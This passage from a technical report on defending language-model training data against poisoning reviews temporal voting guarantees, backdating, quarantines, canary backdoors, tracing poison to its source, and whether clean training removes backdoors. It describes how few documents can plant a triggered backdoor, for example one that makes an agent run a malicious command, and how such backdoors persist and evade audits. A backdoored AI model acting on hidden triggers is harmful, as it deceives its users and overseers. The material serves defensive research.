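Neither measure depends on the number of items. An attack with a million comments posted in July has a duration of one month, while an attack with one comment in January and another in December has a duration of twelve months.

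### One model per month

Their defence, temporal aggregation, works as follows:

1. At the end of each period, the developer trains a new model on the data from the latest n periods.
2. The developer keeps the older models unchanged.
3. To classify an input, the latest k models each choose a label, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

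If an attack has an earliness of τ periods, only the newest τ models can have trained on poison. The older k − τ models finished training before it began. Let A be the number of these older models that vote for the winning label, and B the number that vote for some rival label. The earliness theorem states that no attack with an earliness of τ or less can change the result if, for every rival,

A ≥ B + τ

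with one more vote needed on the left if the rival would win a tie. (This form assumes that τ is no larger than k.)

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned item gives the attacker full control of a model and all τ recent models vote for the strongest rival label. The winning label still has its A votes from the older models, and the rival has at most B + τ. If A is larger than B + τ, the attack can't change the prediction.

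Suppose 24 models are each trained on a different month of data, and an attack begins 8 months before collection ends. The 16 older models vote 13 to 3 for one answer. Even if the attacker makes all 8 newer models vote for the other answer, that answer gets only 3 + 8 = 11 votes and loses to the 13. A nine-month attack could change the result. If the ninth-newest model was one of the 13, the attacker could force a 12 to 12 tie, which the tie rule would decide.

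A developer doesn't need clean data to apply the theorem. If the older models split 13 to 3 on some input, no attack from the last eight months can have changed the answer. The developer can therefore work out a guarantee for each answer as the model gives it, just by counting votes.

### The limit at half the window

The best case for the defender is that all the older models agree, so that A = k − τ and B = 0. The condition then becomes k − τ ≥ τ, or

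τ ≤ k/2

The table shows what this means for 24 monthly models.

| Attack began | Models out of reach | Models the attacker may control | Answer if all the older models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months before the end | 16 | 8 | Safe |
| 11 months before the end | 13 | 11 | Safe |
| 12 months before the end | 12 | 12 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 13 months before the end | 11 | 13 | No guarantee |

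A guarantee based on earliness is impossible if the attack began more than half the window ago, however few items the attacker used. One planted item in each of the last 13 months is enough to void it. An attacker with the patience described in the previous section can get around the guarantee by starting earlier.

Wang and Feizi point out that when n is small, the same vote also limits how many votes a given number of poisoned items can change. If each model trains on a single month, each poisoned item reaches only one model, so three items can change at most three votes. An attacker would need at least 12 items in 12 different months to overturn a unanimous vote of 24 (this report's calculation).

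Real attacks probably need far more documents, because one document rarely controls a model. An attacker who gets 250 documents into a corpus over five years adds about four a month, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their simplest backdoor. If each monthly model needed 250 of its own, compromising 13 of them would take 3,250 documents in 13 months (this report's calculation). Splitting the data by month would then make thinly spread poison much less effective. This benefit is plausible but unproven, because Souly and colleagues did not test models trained on monthly slices.

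A second theorem covers attacks of limited duration, including those that ended long ago. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. These may be anywhere in the window, so the developer has to check that the remaining models outvote the affected ones for every possible starting point. If each model trains on n = 12 months of data, a single month of poison gets into 12 models, so training on more months weakens this guarantee considerably. The earliness guarantee isn't weakened, because a model that finished training before the attack is clean whatever the value of n.

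### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tried the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published from February 2012 to December 2017. The models had to assign each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. For each of the last 35 months, they tested models trained only on earlier months, as a company that updates its classifier monthly would have to.

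All the monthly classifiers used RoBERTa, a published language model, to turn each headline into a list of 768 numbers. Each month, the researchers trained only the small final layer that maps those numbers to a category. Their baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, was right 54.09% of the time.

With 24 monthly classifiers voting, accuracy fell only slightly. For a sizable share of the test headlines, the vote came with a guarantee against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months ahead, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The researchers calculated these guarantees from the votes, without carrying out any attacks. The guarantees don't cover poison in RoBERTa's own training data, which would affect every classifier.

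The method adds little computation to training for a company that already updates its model every month, since it reuses the old models. Answering takes more computation because k models have to run. The increase was small in the headline test, because RoBERTa had to process each headline only once for all 24 classifiers.

A less obvious drawback is that the vote treats real changes in the world the same way it treats attacks. If a country elected a new president eight months ago, only the 8 newest models were trained on data that mentions it, and the other 16 outvote them. The correct answer takes about a year to win the vote. Old data can become misleading quickly. On HuffPost's world news headlines, a single classifier trained on the latest month got 59.00% right, while one trained on the latest twelve months got 25.56%. On travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.30%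 to 62.26%, presumably because travel writing changes slowly and the extra examples helped.

To guarantee an answer against a campaign that began five years ago, the voters would have to cover more than ten years, and the model would accept anything new about five years late. This suits questions with stable answers, such as whether a message is a long-standing type of spam, but works poorly for questions whose answers change, such as who runs a company.

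### Whether attackers can set the dates

The proofs assume that attackers cannot directly set an item's birth date. They can choose when to post an item but cannot make it look older than their attack. This assumption is reasonable for HuffPost, where someone might submit a poisoned headline but the site dates it, and for a company that records when its own users create data. It can fail on the open web, where a page's owner can put any date on it.

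Backdating can change the result of a close vote. In the 13-to-3 example, the leading answer still wins by 13 votes to 11 after an eight-month attack. If the attacker also gets backdated items into two older months whose models voted for that answer, the rival wins by 13 to 11 (this report's calculation).

Dates on the web are unreliable even when nobody is attacking. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before the opening date of each of 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. About a third of the 38,879 pages contained information from after the question opened. At least one page revealed or strongly indicated the answer for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. A language model scored the pages, and its scores exactly matched those of human readers on 76% of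 a sample.

One of those pages gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Others had accurate publication dates, but their owners had kept adding to them, or a sidebar listed recent articles. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists similar causes, and adds that a search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared. A builder who sorted pages by such dates would put new text into old models even without an attacker.

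Dates in software archives can also be unreliable. AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs*, the guide to a large collection of Android apps, warns that the date stored inside an app is "sometimes invalid and/or manipulated". For most apps from Google's store, that date is now 1980.

The age of a domain is no better a safeguard. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, advises customers to block new domains for 32 days after registration, but some attackers get round such rules by registering domains years ahead. The domain that controlled the malware in the SolarWinds attack was registered in 2018 and stayed quiet for two years. In *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, Liu, Li and Xu (2021) looked for domains that had little traffic for months or years and then a sudden burst, and found that 3.8% of them were malicious, against 1.27% of newly registered domains. The comparison covers only old domains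 with this traffic pattern, so it doesn't show that old domains are worse in general. An attacker can also buy a lapsed domain that has years of honest pages in earlier crawls.

Wang and Feizi suggest a better way to date continuously collected data, by when the collector first saw each item. An attacker can't add text to a crawl that Common Crawl published in 2021. As long as the archive is intact, a first-seen date may be too late but never too early, so poison can't get into models older than the attack.

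To use first-seen dates, a corpus builder has to date the text rather than its web address, because addresses can change owners. The builder can do this by comparing the text with older copies, as described under snapshot timing. The builder must also use each passage only in the period when it first appeared. Otherwise, a planted page that stayed online for two years would be in all 24 monthly crawls and reach all 24 models. Dolma 3's software keeps the newest of several near-copies, so a builder who wanted first-seen dates would have to change it to keep the oldest.

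Late dates weaken the guarantee for short attacks. If an attacker posts everything in one week but the crawler takes six months to find it all, the attack affects the voting models as if it had lasted six months. The earliness guarantee still holds, because none of the poison is dated before the attack began.

### From classifiers to language models

A headline classifier can learn something useful from 2,700 headlines, the average for one month at HuffPost. A general language model needs far more text. A developer who split its corpus into 24 parts would get 24 weaker models and have to run all of them for every answer.

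Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured part of this loss in *TiMoE*. They trained six models with 480 million parameters on separate two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. On eight standard tests, the best combination scored 5.6% lower than one model of the same size trained on all the text. They sorted pages by crawl date and note that the text is often older.

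Faro and colleagues designed the system to keep knowledge of the future out of answers about the past, not for security. It blends the six models' probabilities instead of counting votes. With equal weights, a single poisoned model that assigned a malicious next word a probability of 1 would give that word about a one-in-six chance overall, even if the other five models assigned it zero (this report's calculation).

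*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a chain of yearly models, each of which continues training from the previous year's model. By the logic of the proofs, a vote among these models could still give an earliness guarantee, because no model has seen data from after its own year. The vote could give hardly any guarantee about duration, since one poisoned year may affect every model after it.

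Voting on text is also harder than voting on labels. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that changing one token changes the context for every later one, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. Voting on whole answers doesn't help much, because 24 models may write 24 different sentences with the same meaning, and each sentence would get only one vote.

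Researchers divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models collectively choose a particular wrong tool. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

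Choosing a tool is close to classification. For ordinary conversation, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models. Their best method could guarantee that one poisoned example would not change about the first eight tokens, but with nine poisoned examples the guarantee covered only about one token. Voting worked better in practice than the proofs guarantee. When they poisoned 10% of the data with a known attack, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut that to 5.7%.

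These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data, and the groups were not based on dates. A developer could group the examples by month instead, but any poison from pretraining would still be in every copy of the model.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the vote with a test of whether several models could have written the same answer. Given k models, of which the developer believes at least s are safe, the method works like this:

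1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that exact answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, decline to answer.

Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and gives a malicious answer a probability of 0.9, while the other two give it 0.0001. With s = 2, the method accepts that answer about one time in 3,000 (this report's calculation). If all three models give a harmless answer the same probability, the method always accepts it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, or at least 12 of 24 monthly models when s = 13.

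The drawback is that two harmless language models may give each other's long answers almost no probability, and the method then declines nearly everything. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short, tightly specified outputs. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that keeps the rejected answers and, depending on a coin toss, returns one of the better ones instead of declining. For classifiers, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the voting models to calculate how many altered labels they could withstand.

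### Holding new sources in quarantine

A developer with only one model can still hold new text back for a fixed time. Programmers increasingly do this with software packages, and call it a cooldown. An attacker who hijacks a package publishes a malicious version and hopes thousands of projects will install it before anyone notices. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten such attacks, eight of which had less than a week to do harm, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of them. Willison (2026) reports in *dependency-cooldowns* that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits by default.

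*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that cooldowns also make users wait longer for security fixes, and doubts that the benefit is large. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns work only because other people install the package first, get hacked and raise the alarm.

This last objection matters most for training data. A malicious package does visible damage within days, but a planted comment harms nobody during the quarantine, so nobody raises an alarm. If the builder does nothing in that time, the poison is still there at the end, and the attacker only has to start earlier. A six-month quarantine stops only attacks with an earliness of six months or less.

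Delaying the use of data helps more if the builder spends the time looking for poisoning campaigns. Wang and Feizi note that a delay lets detection methods work on more data. A builder who held text from early 2026 for six months could also have removed any Poison Fountain address that participants disclosed on Reddit in that time.

A six-month quarantine leaves the most recent six months of news out of the training data. A builder can reduce this loss by quarantining only sources that are new to the archive and letting established newspapers through, though this gives attackers a reason to buy or hack an established site.

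### Training only on text from before a cutoff

The most drastic rule is to ignore all data collected after a chosen date. If a builder used only text that Common Crawl had archived before 2023, no one who learned about cheap poisoning from the Carlini paper could have planted any of it. The text would still contain hoaxes and campaigns from before then.

Researchers already train models on data from before a fixed date for other reasons. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes chat models with strict cutoffs, built so that economists could test forecasts without the model already knowing the outcome. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) illustrates the drawbacks with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The model did worse on tests of knowledge than an otherwise identical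 model trained on the modern web, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Much of the rest may come from errors in scanning old books, which would not affect a model with a 2022 cutoff.

Even a recent cutoff hurts a model's performance, and the harm grows each year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, reviews earlier findings that language models do worse on text from after their training period. Making the model bigger does not fix this. Further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss, and it would also let recent poison back in.

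Later text can also get past a date cutoff. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but their language model, talkie, could still produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They attribute such leaks to wrong dates in library records and to modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Archived crawls avoid the wrong dates because the crawler dates each page when it collects it.

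Developers also need recent material to turn the model into an assistant. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. If a cutoff keeps an attacker out of the pretraining text, the attacker could still try to poison data like this.

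## Testing the defences and removing poison found late

A team can measure how much poison its defences let through by planting harmless marked documents in its own pipeline and counting how many reach the training set. Some real poison may still be found only after a model has trained on it. A developer who kept good records can then look for the source, but tracing methods have worked mainly on image classifiers and small fine-tuning datasets. Further training on clean data removes some planted behaviours almost completely but leaves others nearly intact, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which has happened.

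### Planting marked documents

The team should plant the documents in its own stored copies of web pages, as Graf and colleagues did, so that nobody else collects them. A test could run as follows:

1. Write harmless documents in several styles, such as random characters, praise for an invented product and false facts about an invented town.
2. Insert them into stored pages of different kinds and ages, and record the page, style, date and hash of each.
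3. Run the usual pipeline and save the output of every stage.
4. Count the marked documents that remain after each stage, and do the same for ordinary documents.
5. Delete the marked documents before training.

By checking how many ordinary documents a stage removes, the team can tell whether it removes mainly poison or just a lot of text. To imitate a patient attacker, the team can insert the same passage into copies of one page saved over several years.

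When a language model rewrites text, it often removes a trigger but keeps the message around it, so searching only for the marker can miss passages whose message survived. The team also has to use human readers or a language model to check whether each passage kept its meaning.

Some testers should know exactly how the filters work and revise their documents after each round. Revising documents this way helped little against ordinary cleaning in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but filters that judge the planted text itself may be easier to evade with practice.

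A team can also test its filter by giving it information a defender wouldn't normally have, as Draganov and colleagues did when they told a judge the attacker's target and method. If the filter fails even then, it is unlikely to catch the same poison without that help. Draganov and colleagues also removed 10% of the data at random and trained on the rest, to check that any improvement came from the filter and not from having less data.

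### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team plants 900 marked documents and counts the survivors.

| Planted text | Planted | After text extraction | After comparison with older copies | After ordinary cleaning | After the poison filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters, added recently | 300 | 216 | 72 | 9 | 0 |
| Fluent praise, added recently | 300 | 216 | 72 | 30 | 27 |
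| Fluent praise, in place for three years | 300 | 216 | 216 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 900 | 648 | 360 | 129 | 108 |

The poison filter lets through the largest share of the poisoned documents that reach it, at 108 of 129 (84%). Text extraction lets through 72%, the comparison with older copies 56% and ordinary cleaning 36%.

Against a patient attacker, the difference between recent and older text matters more than these averages. The comparison stops two-thirds of the recent text but none of the text that has been in place for three years, so 27% of the older praise gets into the corpus, compared with 9% of the recent praise. A team that planted only recent text would have underestimated the risk from a patient attacker by a factor of three.

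None of the random-character documents survived, but the true survival rate may not be zero. If each document survives with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of 300 survives is

(1 − p)^300

If a pipeline lets through 1% of test documents, about one test in 20 will still find no survivors when each test uses 300 documents. As a rule of thumb, zero survivors in n trials rules out survival rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a team that wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials.

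The zero is even weaker evidence about the poison filter, because only nine random-character documents reached it. By the same calculation, the filter could still let through up to 28% of such documents. To test one filter properly, the team should feed several hundred documents straight into it.

The formula also assumes that the documents pass or fail independently. If all 300 use one template on one website, they may pass or fail together, and the test is then closer to a single trial.

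### Training on a harmless backdoor

Counting the poisoned documents that get past the filters doesn't show whether they would change a model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, support an earlier suggestion that developers should add harmless backdoors to large training runs, at several doses. Developers would know the triggers, so they could measure how much of each backdoor remains after each stage of training.

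The developer should choose a behaviour that is easy to measure throughout training, such as Souly and colleagues' switch from English to German. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to track, because a model with no safety training tends to comply anyway. Some doses should exceed the planning figure of 250 documents.

The developer can also plant a backdoor to test the people who audit the finished model, keeping the trigger secret and asking them to find out what is wrong. Ordinary capability tests would probably not help the auditors. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

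Draganov and colleagues also ran more thorough audits on their poisoned models. They asked each model directly about its preferences, had another model question it over several turns, and started its answers with phrases such as "My loyalty is to" to see how it would continue. These audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, but were less effective when the behaviour needed a trigger.

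### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Suppose a developer learns that a network of blogs has carried poison for three years. To find out which models trained on it, the developer needs the provenance record of each page, with its hashes and dates, and also:

- the raw page as the crawler collected it, because later cleaning may have removed evidence

- a list of the training runs that used each item, how often they used it and at what point
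- saved checkpoints, and a list of the later models built from each
- the exact input and output of every reported failure

The raw pages take up far more space than the hashes, but a builder who uses Common Crawl can record each page's location in the public archive instead of storing another copy.

With these records, a developer who knows the bad addresses can look up the affected models. If the developer knows only that a model misbehaves, they have to work backwards from the behaviour to the data.

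### Tracing bad behaviour back to data

One might try to measure how much each training example contributed to the bad output. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried this with influence functions on an image classifier with a simple backdoor, and got less than 69% precision and recall. On a larger image dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They explain that poisoned examples change the model as a group, while each one contributes little.

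Their own method therefore tests groups:

1. Start with an input that the model got wrong, and the wrong answer it gave.
2. Group the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters.
3. Use a fast approximation of removing a group's influence to find groups that did not cause the wrong answer.
4. Discard those groups, divide the rest and repeat until only the likely poison remains.

Shan and colleagues' method needs the model, its full training data and the training details. It achieved at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. They emphasise precision because a false positive could lead to an accusation against an innocent data supplier. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method performs less well when the training data is unbalanced.

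It also did poorly on code-completion models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, found that it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack and the type of security flaw. Their tool, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning data and a report of one bad completion. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour without details such as variable names. A search program then compares the bad code with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model judges whether each of those files contains the same unsafe logic.

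CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in the main tests and cost about $0.33 per report. After the researchers removed the files it had flagged, the attacks worked on at most 3% of prompts. But in one test with only 20 poisoned files, it flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean (this report's calculation). A developer can delete all the flagged files with little loss, but this evidence is too weak to justify accusing their contributors. Gao and colleagues also warn that an attacker could report an invented bad completion to get someone else's data removed, and they recommend that a person review reports first.

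The search works because the poisoned files contain code similar to what the model later writes. It would probably fail on the indirect poisoning described earlier, where the planted text doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes.

For language models in general, finding which training data most influenced an output is an open problem, according to Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train one copy of the model slightly towards the output and another slightly away from it, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take a lot of computation, because the altered models would have to be run on every document.

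Such methods are also hard to check because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, real corpora don't come with a list of the examples that caused a behaviour. The study therefore planted harmful, backdoored and contaminated examples in fine-tuning data for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and scored each method by how highly it ranked the planted examples. A developer could test a tracing tool the same way before an emergency, using a harmless backdoor.

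### How much later training removes

Since tracing may fail, a developer might hope that ordinary post-training has already removed the poison. The evidence varies widely.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Example conversations, then preference training | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
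| Zhang and colleagues | Product preferences and false facts | The same | A consistent bias |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | The same | No measurable effect |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand | Example conversations | A shift of 2.6 percentage points, down from 19.0 |
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | More pretraining | A slow, uneven decline |
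| Souly and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | 100,000 fine-tuning examples | Almost nothing |
| Hu and colleagues | A malicious command after an ordinary-looking file path | Three rounds of post-training | The command on 92.7% of prompts |

Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models in two clean stages. The second, preference training, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The gibberish backdoor persisted through both stages even when they cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens.

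The results differ partly because post-training opposes some behaviours more directly than others. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the third backdoor in the table. Ordinary post-training contains nothing about how to respond to a secret trigger for gibberish. In another test that fits this explanation, Souly and colleagues used about 100 examples of German questions answered in English to reduce the success rate of a German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have had no reason to write those examples.

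However, Zhang and colleagues' models often produced incoherent text when a harmful request included the trigger. They may have been too weak to learn the attack properly, so the attack's disappearance is limited evidence about stronger models.

The form of the poison also affects how well the attack works. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact led to 92.7% success in the largest model, while example conversations led to 3.2%. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned response but leaves a learned belief in place. Clean training even made the backdoor more effective. The success rate was low after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It rose to 92.0% after the first round of post-training and barely changed over the next two.

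That explanation fits Graf and colleagues' results less well, because their poison also stated an opinion as fact but mostly faded. The table shows the shift towards the planted brand when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after training on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
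| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The final 2.6 points may be noise, since clean models of different sizes scored from 51.3% to 56.5% on the same test. When the planted passages had no question-and-answer labels, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

The preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have lasted better because the poison was more varied. It contained answers to thousands of different questions, while each of Graf and colleagues' runs repeated 40 short passages. A model might learn those passages without forming a general preference. Nobody has tested this explanation.

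The studies also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which detects even occasional behaviour. Graf and colleagues measured how often the model rated one sentence as more likely than another, without repeated attempts.

The effect of model size isn't consistent either. Larger models retained less of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' tests but more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' tests. No model in either study had more than 4 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold for commercial models.

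Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, one of Souly and colleagues' models sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. More clean pretraining quickly stopped most of these false activations but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly, so a tester would be less likely to find it by chance.

### Retraining, further training or withdrawal

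A developer who finds poison in a finished model has three main choices.

| Choice | What it achieves | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on cleaned data | Removes everything the model learned from the deleted items | A whole training run | Undiscovered poison is still in the data |
| Train further on clean data | Weakens some behaviours | Usually a small fraction of a full run | The developer can't check the result without the trigger |
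| Withdraw the model | Stops harm through the developer's own service | Users lose the model | Downloaded copies stay in use |

Retraining is the most thorough choice, but *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) warns that it fails if unidentified poison brings the trigger back. As few as 250 missed documents could reinstall a simple backdoor. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove the effect of particular data, but most established methods also fail when the developer has found only part of the poison.

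Restarting from a checkpoint saved before any poison appeared in training rarely helps when the poison is in pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first will on average appear after only 0.4% of it (this report's calculation). Poison in fine-tuning data takes much less compute to remove, because the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later training.

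Further training makes most sense when the developer can measure the behaviour directly. A preference for one car brand needs no trigger, so the developer can test for it before and after the training. If the developer has found a backdoor's trigger, they can write training examples that counter it, as Souly and colleagues did, but this doesn't show whether any other triggers from the same attacker still work.

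If an agent might run an attacker's program, the developer should withdraw the agent before investigating. Before replacing it with an older model, they should check that model's training records, because a patient attacker's documents may have been in its data too.
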